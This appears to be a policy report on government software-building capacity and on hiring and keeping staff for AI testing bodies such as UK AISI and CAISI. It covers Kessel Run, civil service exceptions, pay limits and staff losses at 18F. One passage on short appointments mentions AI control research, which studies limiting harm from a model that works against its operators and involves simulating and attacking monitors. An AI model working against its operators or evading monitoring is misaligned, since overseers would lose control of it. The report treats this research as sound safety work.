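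In 2016 members of the Defense Innovation Board, including its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, visited the operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar and saw officers planning each day's aerial refueling by hand on a whiteboard. The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office then brought together a small team of Air Force staff and programmers from the software company Pivotal. Within months the team had a planning tool in use, at a cost of roughly $2 million. The tool matched tankers more efficiently to the aircraft that needed fuel, so fewer tankers had to fly.

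Published estimates of the savings ranged from about $750,000 to nearly $1.5 million a week. Even at the low end, the tool would have paid for itself in about three weeks. But these were official estimates for a single headquarters, and they compared the tool with a whiteboard. They suggest that nobody had looked closely at the users' problem before, but they are weaker evidence that government teams write better software than contractors.

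The Air Force turned the effort into a permanent unit in Boston called Kessel Run. The unit took over modernizing the operations centers and grew to more than a thousand people, including contractors. In 2021 the center in Qatar began planning its daily missions with Kessel Run applications meant to replace software designed in the 1990s.

That was a much harder job than the tanker tool, which had served one group of officers with one problem. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board cited Kessel Run as evidence that the Pentagon could produce world-class software, but said the challenge was to do it at scale. Six years later, the National Academies committee still treated Kessel Run as an exception. But it liked how Kessel Run and two Navy programs divided the work, with government experts planning and setting priorities and contractors supplying technical staff to work beside them. The committee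 thought this arrangement had apparently succeeded, although it relied on briefings about the programs.

Other parts of the military copied the idea. By 2022 the Pentagon counted 29 "software factories", a term that covers both the shared tools for building and testing code and the units that run them. Critics complained of duplication and few results. *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) calls for technology chiefs to hold the factories to performance measures, and suggests that some might do better with fewer staff and more commercial licenses. Fewer than half of the costly programs that claim to use modern methods told GAO that they use a software factory.

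### The depots that already write weapons code

The Air Force's maintenance depots have written software for decades, though people debating whether the government can do this usually overlook them. Software engineering groups at Hill in Utah, Tinker in Oklahoma and Robins in Georgia employ several thousand people, most of them civil servants. The group at Hill writes updates to the software that runs the F-16. If the aircraft has to carry a new missile, the engineers change the code and test it in a laboratory on the same type of computer the aircraft uses before anyone flies with it. Navy engineers at China Lake in California do similar work for the F/A-18.

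These groups have a legal basis that Kessel Run lacks. Federal law requires the military to keep a core maintenance capacity within the government, and it generally limits contractors to half of each service's spending on depot maintenance. The legal definition of that maintenance includes software. The depots also have a steady income, because weapons programs pay them for each job through a revolving fund.

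In 1998 Hill's software division reached the top of the Software Engineering Institute's five-level scale for disciplined working methods, which few organizations had done. The rating describes how a group works, so it doesn't prove that Hill's code was better or cheaper than a contractor's. Still, the depots' survival counts against the 1987 advice from Brooks's group that the services phase out writing software themselves. Depot engineers often work on the same aircraft for many years, which fits the Air Force's 1989 finding that experience with similar systems mattered most. The depots are weaker evidence that civil servants could design a large new system, because depot engineers mostly maintain code that a contractor wrote.

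### New people: a small cadre or wider literacy

In a report written by McNamara and colleagues, a commission of former officials and technology executives proposed that the Pentagon place a cadre of 50 to 100 experienced software engineers in program offices, commands and other key posts. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had convened the commission. The engineers would work as a network and move to the most urgent problems. In one hypothetical example, an engineer in a program office sees how a supplier's design decision will affect later integration and explains this to the manager in time. Congress had already told the Pentagon to form a cadre of software experts in the defense act for fiscal 2022. The commission's call to "fully establish" one suggests that the work was unfinished.

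At the launch in March 2025, commission members put more emphasis on people who don't write code. Tyler Sweatt, whose company Second Front sells software services to the Pentagon, said being "software literate" meant knowing which questions to ask and understanding a product's limits. Tate Nurkin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the military needs "trilingual" staff who understand programmers, troops and the acquisition rules. Few people have all three skills, but Nurkin thought someone with one could quickly learn the basics of the others. The report therefore recommends courses of about a week for senior leaders and placements of several months in software companies.

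The commission wanted both the cadre and the training, and neither could easily replace the other. At the Defense Science Board's 1987 ratio, a cadre of 100 could fully staff only two programs with 500 contractor programmers each. Spread across 2,000 programs, it would provide one engineer for every 20 programs, enough to review the most important decisions but not to watch the daily work. Training reaches far more offices, but after a week's course a manager might know to ask for the defect records and still need an engineer to tell whether the answer makes sense.

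Green (2026) argues in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved* that AI has changed the choice between building and buying software. In an Army pilot, Green used AI agents to build a searchable collection of acquisition laws and regulations. The work took two weekends, less than 20 hours of attention and about $1,700 in AI charges. Using a standard cost model, Green estimated that a four-person team would have needed more than a year and that the government would have paid a contractor $840,000 to $1.2 million. Green concludes that the Pentagon could write nearly all its software in-house.

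The savings are probably overstated. Green's estimate of 6,000 to 7,000 hours for 9,500 lines of code implies about one and a half lines an hour. Such models rely heavily on the number of lines, which an AI agent can produce with almost no effort. The product was also a prototype for looking up rules, where a mistake does less harm than in an aircraft. Even if Green is right about the savings in writing code, someone still has to check it. Schmidt and Guertin, who have both led the operational test office, warn in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026) that the military can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. As code becomes easier to produce, people who can scrutinize it become more valuable, whether a contractor or a soldier produced it.

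Staffing has meanwhile gotten worse. Of 48 programs that GAO compared with leading commercial practice, 40 reported workforce problems and 37 had lost staff. One lost 38% of its core team in the year to December 2025 and replaced only a third of those who left. GAO doesn't say how many were software specialists, but a program office that loses so many people is unlikely to question its suppliers more closely.

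### Why some reforms lasted

The depot groups have lasted longest, with the least attention from senior leaders. They have a legal claim to the work, customers who pay for each job, and aircrews who notice when an update fails. Kessel Run began with a powerful sponsor and a user who had an obvious problem. It survived the departure of its early leaders largely because it had taken over a task that the Air Force had to fund anyway. The Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists that reported directly to the defense secretary, relied much more on its sponsor and lost nearly all its staff in 2025.

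The pathway had legal standing from the start, but for five years few program managers chose it. Part of the problem is that Congress gives the Pentagon separate funds for developing, buying and maintaining systems, while a program that constantly revises its software does all three at once. The Pentagon has tried a single fund for a few programs, and McNamara and colleagues want to extend that option to all software programs. Hegseth's order gave the pathway strong backing but left the separate funds in place. A later secretary could withdraw the pathway's preferred status with another memo, though abolishing the pathway would take an act of Congress.

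## Hiring specialists under civil service rules

Many Pentagon program offices can't replace the staff they lose. A body that tests AI models recruits in an even tighter market, because AI companies want the same engineers. Governments lose good people because of slow hiring and poor ways of choosing among applicants, as well as pay, which officials and think tanks usually blame. Both hiring problems would cost less to fix than pay.

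### Pay, speed and selection

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most American federal office jobs, had a maximum salary of $195,200 in 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The median is approximate because it comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. At the top of the market, Meta has reportedly offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion.

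The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for researchers. These figures combine a much lower base salary with a technical allowance. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so it is worth about £21,600 a year at that level.

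The £145,000 pay ceiling covers everyone except senior leaders. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) converts it to about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the American scale. The ceiling was the same in a 2025 advert, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. Managers don't necessarily earn more than the researchers. In spring 2026, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* offered between £81,000 and £117,800 for a deputy director to run the institute's recruitment, finance and security.

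Hiring is also slow. British departments took an average of 100 days from publishing an advert to completing basic checks, according to the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023). The highest level of security vetting took an average of 171 days. The American average has also been about 100 days in recent years, against a target of 80 set by the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency. These averages include clerks and prison officers, so they are only a rough guide to specialist posts. But the AI researchers whom UK AISI wants are used to starting work about a week after applying.

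The usual selection methods are also bad at finding such people. Britain and the United States both require open competition for most posts, largely to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to friends. Mahmood complains that the American version imposes rigid ranking and interview quotas. For years, many agencies let applicants rate their own skills in a questionnaire and had personnel staff check the résumés. In December 2024 Congress passed a law that pushes agencies towards real tests of skill. But a personnel officer can apply a scoring sheet fairly without knowing whether an applicant could draw out a model's full ability. If nobody on the panel can judge that, agencies may pay higher salaries and still hire the wrong people.

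### How UK AISI got around open competition

In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of British civil service recruitment. The law requires appointment on merit after fair and open competition, as the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) set out. Section 12 of the act lets the commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them.

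The commission recognizes ten exceptions (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One is for "highly specialist skills", but the commission considered only five requests for it in 2024–25. UK AISI instead uses the exception for temporary appointments, which departments can usually apply themselves for up to two years. They need the commission's approval for anyone at the rank of director or on a director's salary, which starts at roughly £100,000. Experienced research engineers at the institute earn enough to require this approval, so without a special arrangement the institute would have had to seek it separately for each one.

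The commission's answer was the "class approval", which it describes in the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). It works roughly like this:

1. The department explains why open competition would be difficult. UK AISI's case was that it had to start work quickly on an urgent goal, and that other departments didn't have people with the skills it needed.
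2. The commission approves a limited number of appointments in advance, before anyone knows who will fill them. It sets conditions on the type of role and on how the department chooses people.
3. The department assesses candidates under those conditions. At UK AISI they include several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. The department regularly reports whom it has appointed. The commission checks that it has kept to the conditions, and publishes the appointments at director level or equivalent pay.

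The commission allowed a small number of posts at first and raised the limit as the AI Security Institute improved its processes and reporting. Applicants for technical posts now send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews, according to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. This process lets engineers judge other engineers' work directly.

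The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at UK AISI for April to September 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several research engineers. The list leaves out people on lower salaries and anyone whose name is confidential, so the true number of hires was probably higher.

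The commission has since extended class approvals to other organizations, but it issued only ten in 2024–25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines. Another let the government's central digital office borrow specialists from outside organizations. The commission presents the UK AISI pilot as a success but does not say how many days it saved. The best evidence that it worked is the caliber of the people the institute has hired.

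### Foreign recruits and security vetting

Many of the world's AI specialists are neither British nor resident in Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023) explains that the law generally bars "aliens" from the civil service, meaning anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person. Some Europeans with residence rights can take posts not reserved for British nationals. Anyone else needs a certificate to take a civil service post in Britain. A department can issue one if no suitably qualified British national is available or the candidate has exceptional qualifications. Certificates last five years, and the department can renew them.

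UK AISI says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, probably by using such certificates. The leader of its red team, for example, is American. Its policy and operations staff have to meet the normal rules.

Security vetting is harder to get around. Many sensitive posts require a clearance that usually calls for at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. All 15 appointments on the commission's list were for 24 months, so a researcher who moved from San Francisco to take one would typically become eligible for the ordinary clearance just as the appointment ended. The institute can give such people unclassified work, but it needs longer-term residents for tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons.

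### What Britain gave up

The fixed term is the most obvious drawback. A department needs the commission's approval to extend a senior appointment beyond the agreed period. In 2024–25, the commission received 49 such requests from across the whole civil service, approving 41 in full and refusing 2. Another exception lets departments make temporary staff permanent if the commission accepts that the process for assessing them is fair and based on merit.

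The other drawback is a weaker safeguard against favoritism. In the summer of 2024, soon after Labour won the general election, several people with links to the party got civil service posts by exception. The commission opened two reviews. Civil Service World's *Appointments row* (2024) reported that the commission was "largely satisfied" with how departments used the exceptions, but found that departments had occasionally failed to justify an appointment or its length. This dispute shows why a regulator would hesitate to let a department choose its own people, even for a good cause.

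UK AISI's technical interviews reduce that risk because a well-connected candidate still has to solve the problems. Some risk remains because the field is small and interviewers will often know the applicants. Exceptions are fairly common. Departments made 4,498 appointments by exception in 2024–25, about 7% of all civil service recruitment, so UK AISI's share is tiny.

The AI Security Institute still fills some technical posts by open competition. In summer 2026, its advert *Workstream Lead* offered £125,000 to £135,000, near the top of the institute's technical pay scale, for people to run its research teams. Candidates had to present their strategy for a research program, which is a more relevant test than a standard civil service interview. Britain can evidently combine competitive selection with high salaries, but the advert applied the normal nationality rules and ruled out visa sponsorship,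 which would exclude most Americans.

### The American routes

The United States has more ways around its normal hiring rules, but each solves only part of the problem.

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Skips most of the formal process where candidates are scarce or the need is critical | Normal pay scales |
| Excepted service | Hires outside the competitive rules and can approach particular people | Only for categories of post that qualify |
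| Awards and bonuses | Adds up to 25% of salary as a bonus, or 50% with approval, plus smaller awards | Total pay stops at $250,600 |
| Critical position pay | Can exceed that ceiling | Needs approval from the Office of Personnel Management |
| Intergovernmental exchanges | Borrows staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | Temporary, and closed to company staff |
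| Public-private exchange | Brings in company staff for a fixed term | Pentagon only |
| Highly qualified experts | Hires outside the normal rules and pays above the normal range | Pentagon only, for a limited number |
| Special government employees | Lets people keep their private-sector jobs | 130 days a year at most |

The Office of Personnel Management allows direct hire for technical AI roles until 2028, so CAISI's parent department can already avoid much of the slow ranking process. Mahmood thinks attracting suitable candidates is now the bigger challenge. A ceiling on total pay limits how much bonuses can help. An employee at the top of the General Schedule who got a 25% bonus would earn $244,000. A 50% bonus would bring the total to $292,800, but the ceiling would cut it to $250,600, about half the median pay that Mahmood gives for AI companies.

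The Pentagon has the most generous hiring arrangements, but CAISI is in the Commerce Department. Mahmood therefore suggests that Congress let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on the terms the Pentagon offers its highly qualified experts. CAISI's regular appropriation pays for fewer than 30 technical employees, so 20 more experts would make a large difference if Congress also funded their salaries.

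### Two special schemes for cyber staff

The government has tried special personnel systems for cybersecurity specialists before. Congress authorized one, the Pentagon's Cyber Excepted Service, in 2015. It lets cyber units appoint people without the usual competitive ranking and pay extra for scarce skills. The Pentagon built it largely by moving existing posts into it, along with the employees who agreed to switch. Its size is therefore a poor measure of how many new people it attracted, and it is hard to compare with a scheme that had a hiring target.

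In 2014, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the authority for a Cybersecurity Talent Management System, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021. The system addressed three obstacles to hiring. It simplified applications, tested aptitude instead of counting credentials, and could pay as much as the vice president's salary, then about $255,800, or more in rare cases.

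The Department of Homeland Security hoped to hire 150 people through its cyber talent management system in the first fiscal year. With a month left, it had hired four, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). The first hire took six months, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. The year ended with 21 hires, and the total had reached only about 80 by April 2023, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). Meanwhile, the department's cybersecurity agency had hired 516 people in a single year, so it must have found most of them by other routes.

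By June 2024 the department had made 345 job offers through the system and gained 189 employees. Hysen (2024), then its chief information officer, nevertheless told Congress that the system was among the department's most successful tools for attracting cyber talent. He may have been thinking of the recruits' quality, which the totals don't measure. The head of the cybersecurity agency praised them highly. Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the immigration enforcement agency wanted to use the system more because its exam was so demanding.

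Still, new legal powers may not solve the problem. Homeland Security took seven years to turn its authority into a working system, and managers then had to learn unfamiliar procedures. UK AISI instead used an existing exception, without changing the law, and had recruiters whose only job was to find technical people and persuade them to join. That probably explains more of the difference than pay does, since the American system could pay more.

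### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration's main attempt to recruit technologists has run into similar delays. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, which would place about 1,000 people, many early in their careers, in federal agencies for up to two years. The office's director, Scott Kupor, said the government might hire them by the end of March. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, agreed to help train them.

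More than 35,000 people expressed interest in Tech Force in the first month. But by late May 2026 the program had made only 180 to 200 hires, and just 10 had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Kupor told the publication he was learning that government hiring "does take time". FedScoop has since described the first cohort as halfway to its initial goal, which would mean about 500 people if the goal was still 1,000.

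Even half the Tech Force's target would be a large intake by federal standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a scheme for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But the Tech Force is less relevant to AI testing than its size suggests, because its main purpose is to help agencies adopt AI. Someone who can install a chatbot at the Treasury can't necessarily test whether a new model could help build a weapon.

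### Does low pay make the task impossible?

UK AISI shows that governments can recruit some AI specialists without matching industry pay. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Its leaders have included people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, before the company's value rose many times over.

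Someone who leaves a $500,000-a-year job for the institute's top technical salary gives up about $610,000 before tax over a two-year appointment. Someone earning $3 million a year gives up about $5.6 million. The short term may make the loss easier to accept, since a person who would never join the civil service for life might leave a company for two years.

But these examples include only people who accepted jobs. We don't know how many candidates turned the institute down, or whether they were better than those who joined. Some recruits also gave up much less, because they came from universities, nonprofits or the intelligence services. The evidence shows that a government can attract some excellent specialists at these salaries, but not that it can attract everyone it needs.

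The American comparison also suggests that pay is not decisive. UK AISI has more than a hundred technical staff under a pay ceiling almost identical to the General Schedule's, while CAISI has far fewer. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the British offer may look better to local candidates. But CAISI's budget explains more of the staffing gap, because the center could not have afforded a hundred specialists, however many applied.

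### How far mission and prestige can stretch

UK AISI can offer recruits some things that no AI company can. Its researchers work on unreleased models from several competing developers, whereas a company's staff normally see only their employer's. They can also do research without pressure to ship a product, publish some of that research, and advise people close to the prime minister. These attractions depend on companies continuing to provide access and ministers continuing to listen.

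If the institute grew rapidly, it would lose some of what attracts specialists to it. Three hundred people could share early access to models almost as easily as a hundred, provided the institute had enough computing power. But far fewer can brief Downing Street or lead a new field of research, and a larger organization would probably need more of the managers and procedures that its recruits came to avoid. The institute already had around 250 staff of all kinds by spring 2026. Other countries' testing bodies also compete for some of the same people.

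Britain's institute would reach other limits on hiring before it ran out of money. Another hundred specialists at the £145,000 ceiling would cost about £16.7 million a year in salaries and pension contributions, a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget before the promised increase. Yet its careers page listed no technical vacancies in November 2026. The institute may just have been between recruitment rounds, but the page gave no sign of a rapid expansion.

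The supply of people also depends on the job. Only a minority of an evaluation team needs experience building frontier models. Others write test software, maintain servers or analyze results, and a government can recruit them from a much larger pool at salaries closer to what they would earn elsewhere. A government probably can't use mission and prestige to recruit several hundred people who could earn millions, but it may need only a few dozen of them to set the tests and train the rest.

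Short appointments make it hard to maintain even a few dozen specialists. UK AISI reported 15 appointments at senior pay over six months in 2025, which suggests about 30 a year. If everyone left after two years, that rate would sustain only 60 people. To maintain 100, the institute would have to hire 50 a year or persuade people to stay more than three years on average.

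## Keeping specialists once they are hired

A testing body with 100 specialists would have to replace 50 a year if they stayed two years on average, but only 25 if they stayed four. Longer stays also make the team more experienced. If people leave at an even rate and newcomers need six months to learn the job, a quarter of the team is still learning at any time when the average stay is two years, compared with an eighth when it is four.

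Above all, a government needs to keep the working knowledge that lets it run the next evaluation at least as well as the last one. Much of this can stay behind when someone leaves. A successor can reuse the code for a simulated network, the records of earlier runs and the notes on why the team dropped a test. Other knowledge is harder to write down, such as a sense of when a low score comes from the scaffolding rather than the model. People mostly learn that by working beside someone who has it. A team can therefore survive gradual departures if it keeps good records and newcomers overlap with the people they replace. But if everyone leaves in the same month, there may be nobody left who understands the records.

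UK AISI has put a good deal of its knowledge into tools and training that can outlast the tenure of the staff who made them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted its in-house evaluation tools. Some of these users could maintain the tools if the staff who built them left. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, helped develop training there that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Training on that scale spreads a basic understanding of frontier AI, but it won't teach officials to run an evaluation.

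### How American technology teams lost their staff

In April 2025, all 14 employees of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's team of technologists, planned to leave, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* (2025), which relays a report by Politico. Eleven planned to take the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer by the end of that month. The director, Jennifer Hay, described the team's choice as "either we die quickly or we die slowly". The staff blamed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, which they had expected to use them for its modernization work but which passed them over. The team already had problems with hiring freezes and infighting, but every employee said they would have stayed if not for DOGE.

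The team's duties were due to pass to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had formally absorbed it in 2022. But that office was also losing people. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* listed the officials responsible for analytics, acquisition and command-and-control software among the departures. One official said some staff had left because of the administration's cuts and others by choice. A defense official replied that many of the changes matched people better to the office's functions. Even so, the office had fewer experienced people to take on the work of the 14 who were leaving.

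The closure of 18F was even more abrupt. 18F was a civilian consultancy inside the General Services Administration that had helped other agencies build and buy software since 2014, and it counted 450 projects in its first ten years. At 1am on March 1, 2025, Thomas Shedd, who ran the division that contained 18F, emailed its roughly 90 employees and called the office "non-critical", according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025). He wrote that the order came from the top of the administration and the agency. Weeks earlier, Musk had shared a post that called 18F a "far left government computer office" and cited its work on a free tax-filing system.

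Willison, in *18f.org*, quotes a statement in which the staff said the administration had locked them out and that Shedd himself had called them "the gold standard" of civic technology. A lockout leaves no time for a handover. Some of 18F's knowledge survived because it had published much of its code and many of its guides, but agencies with projects under way lost the people who knew those projects best. In May 2025, 80 former employees appealed against their dismissal, arguing that DOGE had unlawfully targeted them and that the government had ignored its own rules on layoffs (Heckman, 2025, *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*).

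The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, narrowly escaped something similar. On the administration's first day, the Office of Personnel Management sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing probationary employees, who include new recruits and some people who have recently changed jobs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that virtually all of the institute's staff were in that category and described the memo as an existential threat to the institute. The mass firing did not happen, and the personnel office later added a paragraph saying that it was not directing agencies to dismiss anyone.

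Any new testing body would face the same danger. American civil servants gain most of their protection against dismissal through length of service, so a new organization is easiest to dismantle in its early years, when it is still working out its methods and has written down the least.

### Three heads of CAISI in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The Washington Post, as summarized by MeriTalk, reported that the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing he had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead reported that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.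 The White House version seems more likely, since a department has little reason to drop its own candidate within days, but both accounts could be partly true.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), and Bennet (2026) gave the same explanation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November ABC News reported that the center still had none.

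The technical work continued under all three. In July, Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still testing frontier models, and its staff still included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. ABC News reported that the center has also lost other staff, but gave no number. A team can run tests for some time without a permanent director, but it is less able to negotiate with companies, argue for money or promise a recruit what the job will be in a year. Raman also has the rest of NIST to run. In defense, reviewers partly blamed turnover for the trouble with both ECSS and OCX, which suggests that such changes eventually do harm.

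Burns's removal may also affect people who never worked at CAISI. A researcher at an AI company who is considering the post must now allow for the chance that the White House will withdraw it within a week.

### Pay or politics

Some specialists leave government because companies pay more, and others leave because politicians close their offices, threaten their jobs or ignore their work. In the American cases, politics did more damage than pay. The administration dismissed all of 18F, the Defense Digital Service's staff said DOGE had driven them out, and nobody involved in either case blamed salaries.

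This evidence is skewed because the press reports when an office closes but rarely when an engineer leaves for three times the salary. Pay may well account for more departures, but people who leave for money usually go one at a time, and the team can learn from them before they go and replace them. A team of 90 with an average stay of four years would lose about 22 people a year. When the administration closed 18F, it cut four times that number in one night and hired no replacements.

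Low pay probably hurts hiring more than retention, because the people who join have already accepted the salary. But their circumstances can change, and a company's offer gets harder to refuse as its shares rise.

Specialists may also leave because of how the British system works. Wallich, who now works for a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff and that slow, restrictive security clearance can keep experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. The institute could fix some of these problems without matching company pay.

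### Changes at the top of UK AISI

The leadership of Britain's AI Security Institute has changed a great deal in 2026, though there has been no purge of its testers. In the spring, its senior staff included Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer and Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. By the end of November, the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

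At the end of September, Leung gave up her full-time posts at the institute and as the prime minister's AI adviser because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's part-time vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons after about two years in the job. He planned to start a nonprofit research organization and remain an adviser to the institute.

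Neither announcement mentioned pay, and neither leader went to an AI company. Both kept a link to the institute, so their successors can still ask them why it made a particular decision in 2024. Irving wrote that bureaucratic friction had in many ways decreased, because a team that uses its freedom to get results tends to get more freedom. If that is right, early success makes it easier to keep people, and a body that loses its leaders before it has results may never earn the same freedom.

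Turnover figures for UK AISI are hard to find. Its headcount doesn't show turnover, because an institute with a steady 100 technical staff could be losing and replacing 10 people a year or 50. The departures of Leung and Irving don't show how often ordinary researchers leave either.

The government also reorganized the institute's parent department in July. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko warned in the House of Lords that such changes take 12 months, which he said equals three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to ensure the institute could keep its momentum. Moving a team between departments does far less damage than dismissing it, but staff may still spend months settling new budgets and reporting lines.

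### What short tours of duty gain and lose

UK AISI's two-year appointments suit a field that changes quickly. Tarassenko estimates that six generations of models would appear during one appointment. Irving gives the example of research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its operators. When the institute began this research, no developer had such defenses in place, so researchers had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind, so testers can now examine real ones.

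Irving was at the institute while this happened, which suggests that staff can also stay current by working with new models. But some knowledge is available only inside the companies. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how developers train their top models. Someone who worked at a developer last year knows roughly how this training is done, but that knowledge will be out of date after they have been away for a few years. Regularly recruiting from companies is one of the few ways a government can renew it.

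The drawback is that departing staff take knowledge of earlier tests with them. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 60% of attempts, while a model from two years earlier managed 20%. Officials want to know whether models have improved that much, but part of the gain may come from better scaffolding or a longer time limit. If everyone who ran the earlier test has left, whether officials can tell depends on how well those staff recorded the setup.

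Security clearance adds to the drawbacks of short stays, because a recruit from abroad may not have lived in Britain long enough to qualify before a two-year appointment ends.

Some specialists need to stay longer than others. Knowledge of how to get the most out of a particular model loses its value within months, but knowledge of statistics, secure test environments or biological weapons stays useful much longer. A government could therefore recruit frontier engineers for short tours and give permanent posts to the people who maintain the test systems and work with the security services. The Air Force's software depots show the value of long service when the subject changes slowly.

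### Moving between companies and government

Short tours also tie testers to the companies they test. A recruit may still own shares in a former employer and have friends there. Someone on a two-year contract has to think about the next job, which may well be at one of the companies being tested. This could make a tester reluctant to embarrass a developer, even if the company has not promised a job or applied pressure.

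Selling the shares removes the most obvious conflict, but it can be costly. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic stake after joining and called the sale "expensive" but right. The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. Ignoring dilution by later investors, a stake worth $10,000 in early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million at that valuation. Few researchers could afford to give up such a gain, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at all.

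Another remedy is recusal, in which officials stay out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest. Under American ethics rules, federal employees should generally avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. That would cover half of a two-year tour and keep a former OpenAI engineer away from the models they understand best. Neither recusal nor selling shares addresses the conflict created by the hope of a future job in industry. Britain can make senior officials wait up to two years before taking a related private job, but a long wait would deter the people short tours are meant to attract.

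Some people hold public and private roles at the same time. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, questioned Matt Clifford's position in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter of September 4. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI. He had taken what Onwurah described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post.

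Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the AI minister what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from passing to Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be serious enough to require a change of role instead of recusal. ARIA doesn't test frontier models, so the case is not evidence that anyone influenced an evaluation. But recusal works badly for the chair of an agency with so much AI research, because Clifford might have to withdraw from a large share of its business.

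Governments can also be too strict about company ties. Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic, while UK AISI chose former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff for some of its leadership posts. The White House seems to have objected to Burns more because of its quarrel with Anthropic than because of any financial interest he had. A general ban on people from the leading companies would exclude many of those who know how developers build and test their models.

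## What government testers of AI have found and missed

A testing body can hire well and still find little that developers don't already know. UK AISI has published enough results for outsiders to check whether it can judge a developer's safety report, repeat the developer's tests and find what the developer missed. CAISI has kept most of its work private, so its record is harder to assess.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

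UK AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

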